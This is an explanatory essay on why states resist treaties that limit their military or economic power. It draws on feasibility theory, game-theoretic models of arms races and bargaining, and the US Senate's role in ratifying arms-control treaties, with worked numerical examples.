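# Political feasibility of treaties and policies that require states to give up military or economic power

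## What is being asked of states, and what makes it politically feasible?

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, where Donald Trump said of nuclear weapons: "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." The three leaders issued a declaration against nuclear war but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

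Many proposals for lowering catastrophic risk are politically difficult because they would require states to give up military or economic power. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill a large part of humanity or cripple civilisation. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, set the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population, and their list of possible causes includes nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, artificial intelligence and asteroids. Guarding against an asteroid strike requires little more than money, telescopes and some co-operation between space agencies. Other dangers come from things that governments own or that make their economies grow, so reducing those dangers means giving up warheads, a technological lead or a share of output.

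### A scale of sacrifice

Treaties and policies vary widely in how much power they require states to give up. The least demanding only require states to talk and notify one another. Xi Jinping proposed a step of this kind at Shenzhen when he called for crisis-communication mechanisms to reduce misjudgment, as reported in Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026). Others cap the growth of what states have. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Cuts in forces or output are more demanding than caps. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits of its own. Burning less coal to meet a climate target is also a cut of this kind. A state can also give up a whole capability, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done with poison gas. The most demanding proposals require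 states to hand authority to an international body. The United States proposed this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have given a United Nations agency control of dangerous atomic work in every country, but the Soviet Union refused.

The order is rough because the same step demands more of some states than of others. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, puts China's stock at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stocks at more than 5,000 each. A cap at present levels would hold China to roughly an eighth of either rival's stock, while the United States could retire a few hundred old warheads with little effect.

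Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, and it may leave large arsenals in place, as New START did. Disarmament means reducing a class of weapons towards zero, with abolition as the end point for nuclear weapons. Both usually depend on verification, which is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the parties keep their agreement. Treaties differ widely in how much verification they provide. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of about 500 staff, with inspectors and an annual budget of around €70 million. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and no inspectors, by Rhodes and Kemp's count. Attempts to negotiate a verification system for it failed in the early 2000s.

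But evidence of cheating is of limited use if nobody can act on it. Unlike a householder who hands in a gun and can still call the police, a state that hands in its weapons has no government above it to call. The closest substitute, the United Nations Security Council, cannot act against any of its five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, because each holds a veto. Rhodes and Kemp find that even treaties covering catastrophic risks often lack clear means of enforcement. Vladimir Putin acknowledged this at Shenzhen when he told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. So a state that disarms must rely on its remaining strength, on its allies, or on its rivals continuing to find the bargain worth keeping.

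### Unlikely or impossible?

People who reject the upper steps of the scale often call them infeasible, which can mean two different things. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed a test for each meaning, both quoted in full in Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). The categorical test is whether any hard constraint rules the outcome out. Hard constraints can be permanent, like contradictions and the laws of nature, or temporary, like the absolute limit of a budget or the lack of a technology that hasn't been invented yet. The comparative test is how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries, given the soft constraints, which are economic, institutional and cultural facts that make success less likely but not impossible.

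Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, wrote the two ideas as probabilities. Let O be an outcome and A an action open to some agent, and read the upright bar as "given". Then O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if

P(O | A) > 0 for at least one such A,

and its degree of feasibility is

P(O | A) for the best A available.

Universal nuclear disarmament, one of Lawford-Smith's examples, passes the yes-or-no test because no law of physics rules it out. If no instrument could find the last few hidden bombs, *verified* abolition would face a hard constraint until one could. The serious disagreement is about how large the second number is.

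How feasible an action is depends heavily on whose effort is assumed. Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent in question tries, because otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by not trying. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) quotes the standard example, from the philosopher David Estlund, of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy and therefore feasible, even though you will almost certainly never do it. Lawford-Smith does count other people's reluctance as a soft constraint, because it is part of the circumstances in which you act. For example, Kim Jong-un could readily let North Koreans leave, but taking them in is much less feasible for Australia because it depends on Kim.

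Similarly, an American government that set out to scrap its own nuclear arsenal could probably do so, but abolition requires the other eight nuclear-armed states to scrap theirs too. Suppose one of the nine does all it can for abolition and each of the others has a 90% chance of following. The chance that all eight follow is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. If each has a 50% chance, the figure drops to 0.4%. This calculation treats the eight decisions as independent, but they aren't, because India watches China and Pakistan watches India. One state's disarmament might lead its neighbour to disarm, and one refusal might stop the rest.

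Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, shows that a feasibility test gives implausible results if it assumes that everyone tries at once. If everyone on earth tried to touch their own nose next Tuesday, nearly all would manage it, so the test would rate this as highly feasible, more so than a planned goal in a football match. By the same reasoning, universal kindness would be a better route to world peace than reform of United Nations peacekeeping. Arguments for nuclear abolition are prone to this mistake. All nine nuclear-armed governments would very probably succeed if they all tried, but we learn almost nothing from this about whether abolition is feasible. Lawford-Smith largely avoids the problem because she assumes effort by only one agent at a time and counts a group as an agent only if it has a procedure for deciding together, which the nine states lack.

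A state's reluctance can also depend on what it is offered. Southwood and Goodin, in *Infeasibility as a normative argument-stopper*, discuss open borders, which some rich states could introduce if they tried, though none has the will to try. On their account, an act is feasible only if the agent would be likely to succeed if it tried, and is not so set against trying that even serious threats and rewards would fail to move it. They compare two pianists who never play "Chopsticks". One has a horror of the piece that no reward could overcome, while the other finds it dull but would play it for a new Steinway. A government that would disarm in return for money, technology or a security promise resembles the second pianist. But someone must be able to make the offer. Stemplowska counts any conceivable incentive, including immortality, which no negotiator can offer.

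David Wiens objects to the line between hard and soft constraints because money, institutions and political will are finite too, so hard limits lie behind the soft ones. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that the relevant limits are those of the particular agent. A US senator, for example, needs far less time and money to change a law than a group of volunteers does. Silva seems right about that, but part of the objection survives in Hamlin's point that actions feasible one at a time may not be feasible together. A government might be able to scrap its nuclear weapons or hold its defence budget flat, but not both if it had to replace the warheads with tanks and aircraft.

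Carey responds to these disputes by accepting that people use claims about feasibility for several purposes, including deciding what deserves discussion, assigning blame, predicting and comparing. Estlund's chicken dance example is about blame, and for that purpose it makes sense to disregard an agent's own reluctance. We can't disregard reluctance so freely when predicting what will happen to a treaty, because a state is made up of many people, and most of them are part of the circumstances its leader faces. For example, a president may try hard for a treaty that the Senate will not approve. In the sense that matters for treaties, political feasibility is therefore how likely states are to adopt a measure and keep it if people with the power to do so try, given existing interests and institutions.

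### How feasibility changes

Interests and institutions change. Silva's example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6% of Americans in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Some people changed their minds, and younger, more tolerant people replaced others who died. Wiens would say that the reform was feasible all along, by a long and complicated route. Silva answers that its chances really were low in the 1980s and rose later. The disagreement matters little in practice, since on either view a campaigner in 1988 would have been badly mistaken to treat the polls as permanent.

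The example applies only partly to weapons. Same-sex marriage needed a change of opinion in one country and exposed nobody to attack, whereas a disarmament treaty needs the governments of several rival countries to be willing at the same time. Feasibility can also fall, as it did after the United States and Russia agreed on New START in 2010, and they had no replacement when it expired.

Legislators can sometimes reduce resistance to a law by delaying its effect for many years, until the people who would oppose it now have less at stake. Silva calls this a sunrise law. France's 2017 plan to end sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040 follows the same logic. Silva adds that sunrise laws work best where later politicians cannot easily repeal them. That is a problem for weapons treaties, most of which let a party withdraw on a few months' notice.

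Opinions about whether a proposal is feasible can affect whether it is. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes how people stop considering a proposal once they judge it infeasible. This is harmful when the judgment is wrong, and Southwood lists several ways that happens. People confuse "unlikely" with "infeasible", call a proposal infeasible because they think it is wrong, or reject it because one version of it cannot work. For example, someone might dismiss a carbon-neutral economy because a carbon-neutral economy *without higher petrol prices* is infeasible. A similar mistake with nuclear weapons would be to reject every deep cut because one government cannot safely disarm alone.

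Current Affairs' *ignore all arguments about what is politically feasible* (2019) takes the point much further. It criticizes the US senator Dianne Feinstein, who had told a group of children asking for action on climate change that she knew from long experience what could pass the Senate. The article argues that such measures fail partly because senators like her give up before the fight begins. A senator's forecast does have a small effect on the vote, but it does not follow that people should ignore all arguments about feasibility. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible*, is more careful. It warns that some criticisms are self-fulfilling prophecies but still welcomes accurate estimates of what politics will allow. Between rival states, optimism in one government is not enough. If each government expects the other to keep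 its missiles, each will keep its own, and both forecasts will come true. To break that pattern, a government has to change its rival's expectations, which is harder than changing its own.

### Three tests

A measure should be judged separately on whether states will sign it, whether they will comply with it, and whether it lowers the risk, because it can do well on one of these and badly on another. Lawford-Smith similarly calls an outcome accessible if some agent's action could produce it and stable if it would last once in place, and treats its desirability as a separate question from its feasibility.

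The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention shows that states can join a treaty without complying with it. It did not require them to admit inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined, then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years. The Shenzhen declaration, by contrast, requires so little that the three leaders who endorsed it within a day will find it hard to break. It removes no warheads. It lacks depth, which is the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

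Lawford-Smith suggests weighing feasibility against desirability, so that a very good outcome can be worth pursuing at long odds. Roughly, then, the value of attempting a measure is

P(states sign) × P(they comply, given that they signed) × the reduction in risk if they comply.

In an invented example with full compliance, a modest measure that has a 90% chance of adoption and would remove 1% of the risk reduces the expected risk by 0.9%. A sweeping measure that would remove half the risk reduces it by more if its chance of adoption is above 1.8%. By this arithmetic, even a remote chance of abolition looks attractive, and many of its supporters reason this way.

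Lawford-Smith concedes that a shortcut like this formula ignores the risks of the attempt and will sometimes give the wrong answer. The omission is serious for weapons. If rivals cheat on a climate treaty, a state that complied has spent money and the planet still warms, but a state that gives up its weapons while a rival secretly keeps some may be in more danger than if nobody had signed anything. The formula therefore needs to subtract the probability of a broken agreement multiplied by the harm that would follow. For the most ambitious measures, that amount could be larger than all the other terms combined.

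## Why do states refuse agreements that would leave them all better off?

The world's governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of world output, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Part of that money only cancels out what rivals spend. If two hostile neighbours each buy a hundred missiles when they could have agreed to buy none, both are poorer and may be no better placed against each other than before. Coe and Vaynman call this a puzzle of the same sort as war, and a harder one, because wars are rare while almost every state arms almost all the time.

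The puzzle about war has a simple arithmetical form. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two states in dispute over $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and there are many such splits, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

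p − c_A and p + c_B.

This bargaining range is as wide as the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling. It doesn't require goodwill, since every dollar one state gains in the example is a dollar the other loses. Conflicting interests alone therefore don't explain why states fight or arm. Something must also stop them from finding a bargain or keeping it.

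One obstacle is that states hide how strong they are. In 1903 Russia made no real concessions to Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

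Secrecy is a poor explanation of long rivalries, though, because rivals learn about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. A state can also show a rival its weapons more easily than it can prove its resolve. It can let inspectors in, but they may also see military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. The explanations below would apply even if states knew a great deal about each other.

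### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two games model the choice between restraint and arming. In both, two states each decide without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in the order given in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978).

| Outcome for a state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
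| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 3 |
| It arms, its rival does not | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival arms, it does not | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters will eat well if all stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. When states face the same situation, none wants to cheat a partner it can trust, so each would arm only out of fear that the other side will.

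How much trust a state needs depends on the stakes. If we treat the numbers as amounts and q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above 50%. If a state caught unarmed might not survive, and we replace the 1 with −10 to reflect this, the state needs to be about 92% sure that its rival will hold back. Jervis illustrates the same point with the period after the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain, as an island, could wait to see what an ambitious neighbour would do, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, reacted to every disturbance.

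If the stag hunt is the right description, states refuse restraint when they are vulnerable and suspicious, and the remedy is to reassure them and make them harder to destroy. Fearon doubts that it explains much, because two governments that both prefer mutual restraint should be able to say so and act on it. His objection would hold if each could see the other's preferences, but a government that hoped to arm alone would make the same friendly promises. Jervis adds that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors.

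In the prisoner's dilemma, a state has reason to arm even if it doesn't fear its rival. Arming gives it a higher payoff if its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) and also if its rival arms (2 rather than 1). So both arm and get 2, although both could have had 3. If they play only once, promising not to arm doesn't change this, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

Repetition can change the result. Let the discount factor, written δ, be the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. A state with a δ of 0.9 treats a benefit of 10 next year as worth 9 now. Suppose that each state holds back until it sees the other cheat, and then arms for good. Permanent restraint is worth

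3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If the rival notices cheating after one period, the cheat gets 4 once and 2 for ever after, which is worth

4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if δ is 0.5 or more. If the rival takes two periods to notice, the cheat collects 4 twice, and restraint then requires δ² to be at least 0.5, which means a δ of about 0.71. For a delay of n periods the condition is

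δⁿ ≥ 0.5.

A state with a yearly δ of 0.9 will therefore keep to a limit if its rival would catch it within six years, but not if it could cheat for seven. On this account, agreements fail when cheating takes a long time to detect, retaliation is weak, or governments care little about the future. Better detection is the obvious remedy. Another, recommended by Jervis, is to break a large exchange into a series of small ones, so that no single act of cheating greatly benefits the cheater or harms the other side.

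The calculation assumes that the victim can always catch up and punish the cheat. If cheating brings a lasting advantage, the cheat gets 4 in every period, and no discount factor is high enough to deter it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is shot cannot retaliate, so neither is deterred by the prospect of sharing the town for a long time. The danger for an arms treaty is breakout, a fast or secret move by a party to regain or exceed a capability it had agreed to limit. A hundred hidden warheads matter far more to a state that has none of its own than to one that has thousands.

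A long future also makes states haggle harder over the terms of an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can only keep or break a single agreement, but real negotiators first have to choose among many possible agreements, some better for one side and some for the other. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon modelled two stages, in which states first bargain over terms and then decide whether to keep them. When states care more about the future, they are more willing to keep a deal, but they also bargain harder because they will have to live with its terms for longer.

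Current talks show this second effect. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow are afraid to look eager, in case the other side demands political concessions in return for a treaty. Some Russian officials, for instance, would rather save arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. Weisiger also thinks that leaders do not feel what they lose by having no agreement, because nothing as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis has happened recently.

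### The security dilemma

In the games above, a state chooses whether to arm. The security dilemma is the situation in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Window bars protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but few military measures are like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British intended. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half right because it left out the threat Germany faced at sea.

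Governments often fail to see themselves as a threat. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the treaty founding NATO was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Bible's line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. An official who believes this will treat a rival's protest as proof of bad intentions. Officials may also overlook the option of restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

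Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose defence has the advantage, and each of two rivals can offset a dollar of the other's forces with 50 cents of its own. If one adds $100 million, the other adds $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking until total spending levels off at about $200 million. If attack has the advantage and each dollar takes $1.50 to offset, the responses are $150 million, then $225 million, and they keep growing.

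The balance between attack and defence also affects how a crisis develops. In 1914 most European governments expected a quick war that favoured whoever moved first, so they hurried to mobilise. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defender a great advantage. Jervis thinks that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

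The other condition is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a peaceful state can show its intentions through the weapons it buys, and its neighbours will get some warning if those intentions change. Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous combination, because attack seemed to have the advantage and defensive weapons did not clearly differ from offensive ones. Nuclear powers would be safest, on this analysis, if each relied on missile submarines that the other could not find. One side's submarine missiles do not threaten the other's submarines, so each can ignore how many its rival builds.

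According to the theory of the security dilemma, states resist limits most when attack looks easy and intentions are hard to read. This implies that agreements should change the kinds of weapons states hold, and sometimes where they put them, more than the number. The naval agreements of 1922 did something like this in the Pacific. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan too weak to defeat the American navy far from home, and the Americans without the bases they needed to attack Japan easily. The arrangement suited both countries while neither wanted to expand, but it could not survive Japan's later decision to conquer its neighbours.

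This remedy can conflict with disarmament. If well-hidden missiles make both sides feel safe, cutting them to very low numbers could make a surprise attack look possible again. A policy that eases the security dilemma may therefore preserve arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity.

Fearon points out that the theory explains why one state's weapons frighten another, but not why two frightened states fail to negotiate a solution. The debates over relative gains and the commitment problem are attempts to explain that failure.

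### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that scholars who were hopeful about international institutions had concentrated on cheating and missed this second worry. A state may refuse a deal that nobody will break because it leaves a rival too far ahead. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula. If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the deal is worth

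U = V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much it minds the gap. If a deal brings it 3 and its partner 5, the value is 3 − 2k. The state accepts if k is small and refuses if k is above 1.5, although it would have been richer with the deal.

Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the formula shows how the worry undermines restraint even when the deal itself is equal. Mutual restraint is still worth 3 and mutual arming 2, because neither leaves a gap. But a state that arms alone now gets 4 + 3k, since it also enjoys being 3 ahead. The discount factor that it needs in order to hold back rises from 0.5 to

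(1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k),

which is 0.8 when k is 1. In the stag hunt a mild concern does no harm. Arming alone is worth 3 + 2k there, so mutual restraint, at 4, stays the better outcome as long as k is below 0.5.

These results agree with the political scientist Duncan Snidal's 1991 reply. He accepted that relative gains can prevent co-operation between two states, but argued that they matter much less where the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma or where more than two states are competing. Suppose a deal brings one state 3 and its partner 5, while a third state gains nothing. The first state falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the outsider. Its two competitors gain an average of 2.5, so it does slightly better than average. A state with many rivals would be foolish to turn down such deals, because the others would make them without it.

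Snidal's argument applies better to trade than to weapons, because two countries that trade gain wealth relative to those that stay out, while two that scrap missiles become weaker relative to those that keep theirs. A third rival therefore makes it harder for two states to agree on arms cuts. For example, if the United States and Russia cut their arsenals by equal numbers, they would stay level with each other but lose part of their lead over China.

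Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that a state has reason to worry about relative gains only if its rival could turn a larger share into military strength and use that strength without unacceptable losses. If the losses from war would be too great for it to be a serious option, the state can accept the same uneven deal. I think this is the most useful version of the idea, because it replaces a fixed attitude, k, with the question of whether the extra gains could be used in a war, which a negotiator can examine.

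American and Soviet negotiators argued for years over the exact number of warheads, although Powell's reasoning implies that two states able to destroy each other should care little about it. Jervis's explanation is that the numbers matter if either government believes a larger arsenal gives it an advantage in a crisis, because that belief makes it less willing to back down. He thought the side with fewer missiles could weaken this effect by insisting that the difference was meaningless.

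If relative gains are the obstacle, close rivals will reject lopsided deals even when cheating is impossible, and they will be stricter about weapons than about trade. Negotiators can divide the benefits more evenly or offer a side payment, which is money, technology or a security promise given to a state for joining or complying.

### The commitment problem

A division that is fair today may not last if the deal itself changes which state is stronger. The commitment problem is that a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit an advantage it gains later.

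Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, war would cost each 10, and each has an even chance of winning. War is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so either state can expect a share between 40 and 60. Say they split the prize equally. One state then considers a treaty that requires it to scrap some missiles, which would cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. War would then be worth 30 − 10 = 20 to that state and 70 − 10 = 60 to its rival. The state could therefore expect a share between 20 and 40, less than the 50 it has now.

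| | Before the concession | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning a war | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| What war is worth to it | 40 | 20 |
| What war is worth to its rival | 40 | 60 |
| The share it can expect | 40–60 | 20–40 |

The rival may promise to let the state keep its 50. But once the missiles are gone, the rival could get 60 by fighting, so it will demand more than the 50 it promised to accept. No promise to leave the state more than 40 is credible. Even if the treaty also saved the state 5 in military spending, it would end up with at most 45, less than the 50 it has now. It therefore refuses, even though both sides would be better off if they could scrap the missiles and keep the equal split.

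In this example the problem arises without confusion or unusual aggression, and Fearon stresses that it remains even when states understand each other's motives perfectly. He cites Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to help defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and their refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

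Power can also shift without any treaty, for example because one economy grows faster. The declining state then cannot protect itself by refusing to sign, and may think about attacking while it still can. According to Fearon, what it fears is less a future attack than the poor terms it will have to accept in peacetime. German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about Russia's growing army. In his model, a rising rival has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and a higher chance p₂ from the next period onwards. The declining state attacks if

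δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is what war would cost it. Let the rival's chance rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and let c equal one period's benefit from the whole prize. With a δ of 0.7 the left side is −0.01 and the right side 0.09, so the state stays at peace. With a δ of 0.9 the figures are 0.13 and 0.01, and it attacks.

Concern for the future therefore supports restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the balance of power stays the same, but encourages war in Fearon's model, where the balance is about to change. Tingley (2011) tested a version of Fearon's model in laboratory experiments in which students divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Bargaining failed more often when further rounds were more likely. Students playing for small sums may not behave like governments, but the result counts against the idea that longer relationships always help.

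Powell found one condition behind several kinds of commitment problem, including fear of a rival's growth, the temptation to strike first and disputes over strategic territory. Peaceful bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. The missile example is exactly at this threshold, since the shift is 20 and war would waste 20. If the concession cut the state's chance of winning to 0.25, it could expect only 15 to 35 after disarming, so it would rather fight at once for 40. Usually, however, the state can just keep its missiles, so a smaller shift is enough to prevent a disarmament treaty than to start a war.

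Making concessions in small steps, each of which changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, can prevent fighting but may eventually eliminate the state that makes them. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined this for territory. If the odds of winning change smoothly as land changes hands, the states never fight, but the weaker bargainer may give up its land a slice at a time because no single slice is worth a war. In the simplest case, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. If war would cost the weaker bargainer one year's benefit from all the land, and it values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, it loses 1% of the total land every year. Starting from an equal division, it disappears in about fifty years.

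The outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. If a little more land makes victory much more likely, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If land matters less, Fearon's model leads to a stable and roughly equal division from almost any starting point. A state may fight, however, to avoid a single concession that would shift the odds sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass that would decide the next war. Powell calculates that the shift must be fairly large to guarantee war. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession must shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points.

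Small steps reduce the risk of war without protecting the state that takes them. A government that disarms gradually while its rival does not could accept, one step at a time, a result it would have rejected at the start. The better remedy is to keep the balance of power even throughout. If both states in the missile example scrap forces so that each still has a 50 percent chance of winning, the range stays at 40 to 60 and neither has to rely on a promise.

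States can also bargain over power directly. A rising state has a reason to limit how strong it becomes if this prevents an attack. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others gain some too. Such bargains require the parties to estimate how much each concession will change the odds of winning a war, which is hard for missiles and harder for a technology whose military value nobody yet knows.

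### Where realists and institutionalists disagree

Realists and institutionalists draw different lessons from these obstacles. Realists hold that states must look first to their own power because there is no government above them. Institutionalists agree that there is none, but think treaties and international organisations can still help states to co-operate. Institutionalists tend to emphasise cheating, which inspections and repeated dealings can reduce, while realists emphasise relative gains and future shifts in power, which remain even if everyone complies.

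In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis describes the dispute between realists and institutionalists as one over how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states want security, and not simply over how much conflict there is. Institutionalists look at an arms race and see a good deal of waste that better arrangements could have prevented. Realists are more likely to think that the two sides wanted incompatible things and that no inspection body would have changed this.

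In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former US defence official, argues that China and Russia want to replace the American-led order and so will not accept meaningful limits on the forces they need to do it. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least, as between friends such as Britain and the United States.

Opposed aims prove less than Trachtenberg claims, because the two states in the $100 example want exactly opposite things and still have a range of bargains that both prefer to war. His evidence of cheating is more troubling. He cites a long record of Soviet and Russian violations, including of the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet build-up that followed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The violations are a reason to demand quicker detection and a credible response. The build-up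 is different because the treaty on defences left both sides free to add offensive missiles that it did not restrict.

Trachtenberg is more convincing about China's present incentives. A state that expects to be stronger in ten years has little reason to accept a cap now, because the cap would hold its bargaining position at today's level. Even thorough inspections would not remove that objection. China might reconsider if the United States and Russia offered large cuts, as it has asked them to, or if it came to believe that they would add enough weapons to cancel out the gain from its build-up.

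## How much do leaders lose at home by giving up power?

A president who agrees terms with a rival state still has to get them past legislators, generals and voters, though models of bargaining between states usually treat each state as a single player. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described this as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with a foreign government and with the people at home who must ratify the result. They may ratify it formally, as a parliament does, or informally, as an army or a ruling party may. Putnam called the set of terms that could win enough support at home a win-set. A treaty is possible only if it lies within the win-sets of both countries.

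Suppose that Russia will scrap 300 missiles if the United States scraps at least 200, and that the American president would scrap 400. If the 100 senators are ranked from most to least willing to make cuts, the 51st would accept a cut of up to 250 missiles, and the 67th a cut of up to 150. If a simple majority could approve the treaty, any American cut between 200 and 250 would pass. If approval takes 67 votes, no treaty is possible, although both governments want one.

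A reluctant legislature can sometimes help a negotiator. If the 67th senator would accept giving up at most 210, the president can honestly tell Moscow that the Senate will not approve more, and so give up far fewer than 400. An international bargain can also make a policy possible at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Some officials in each country already wanted their own country's policy but were losing the argument. Putnam thought they won it because each government's promise depended on the other's.

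### The Senate's two-thirds rule

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 attend. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Only four Republicans supported it, and one Democrat voted "present", according to USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

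The test ban would have failed even under a simple majority rule. But the Senate had only 45 Democrats, so under the two-thirds rule Clinton needed at least 22 Republicans, and persuading a few moderates would not have been enough. Leading senators from both parties tried to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001, but their talks collapsed that day.

Many of the treaty's opponents said they shared its aim. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* described a consensus among Senate Republicans that the United States should continue its own halt to nuclear testing. They voted against making that halt binding because they doubted that monitors would catch small secret tests and that American warheads would stay reliable for decades without testing.

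The two-thirds rule made more difference to New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Democrats held 57 seats and could have passed it alone under a simple majority, but Barack Obama needed at least nine Republicans and had to make large concessions to win their support.

### What ratification costs

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explained in 2018 why some presidents pay more than others for the same kind of treaty. Hawks are politicians who favour confrontation with rivals, and doves are those who favour compromise. In the model, each politician judges a level of military spending by

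U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

where m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military and r is the share that its rival spends. The first term falls as military spending leaves less for everything else. The second rises as the country gains strength relative to its rival, and g, which is higher for hawks, measures how much the politician cares about that. The politician's ideal level of spending works out as

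m = √(g × r) − r.

Suppose the country spends 20% of its resources on its military and the rival spends 10%. A hawk with a g of 0.9 thinks 20% is right, but would want to cut to about 16% if the rival halved its spending. A dove with a g of 0.4 would want to cut to 10% even if the rival cut nothing, and to about 9% if the rival halved its spending. So if the hawk proposes a treaty, senators can infer that the hawk expects the rival to comply, but they can infer very little from the dove's proposal because the dove would want to cut anyway.

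Most senators cannot judge a rival's intentions, so they look to colleagues who specialise in defence. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than other senators and can demand something for their endorsement, usually funding for weapons that the treaty does not cover. A senator who endorsed an arms treaty in return for a new bridge would look corrupt and would not reassure anyone. In the model, other senators can still learn from an endorsement given in return for weapons funding, because the specialist would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

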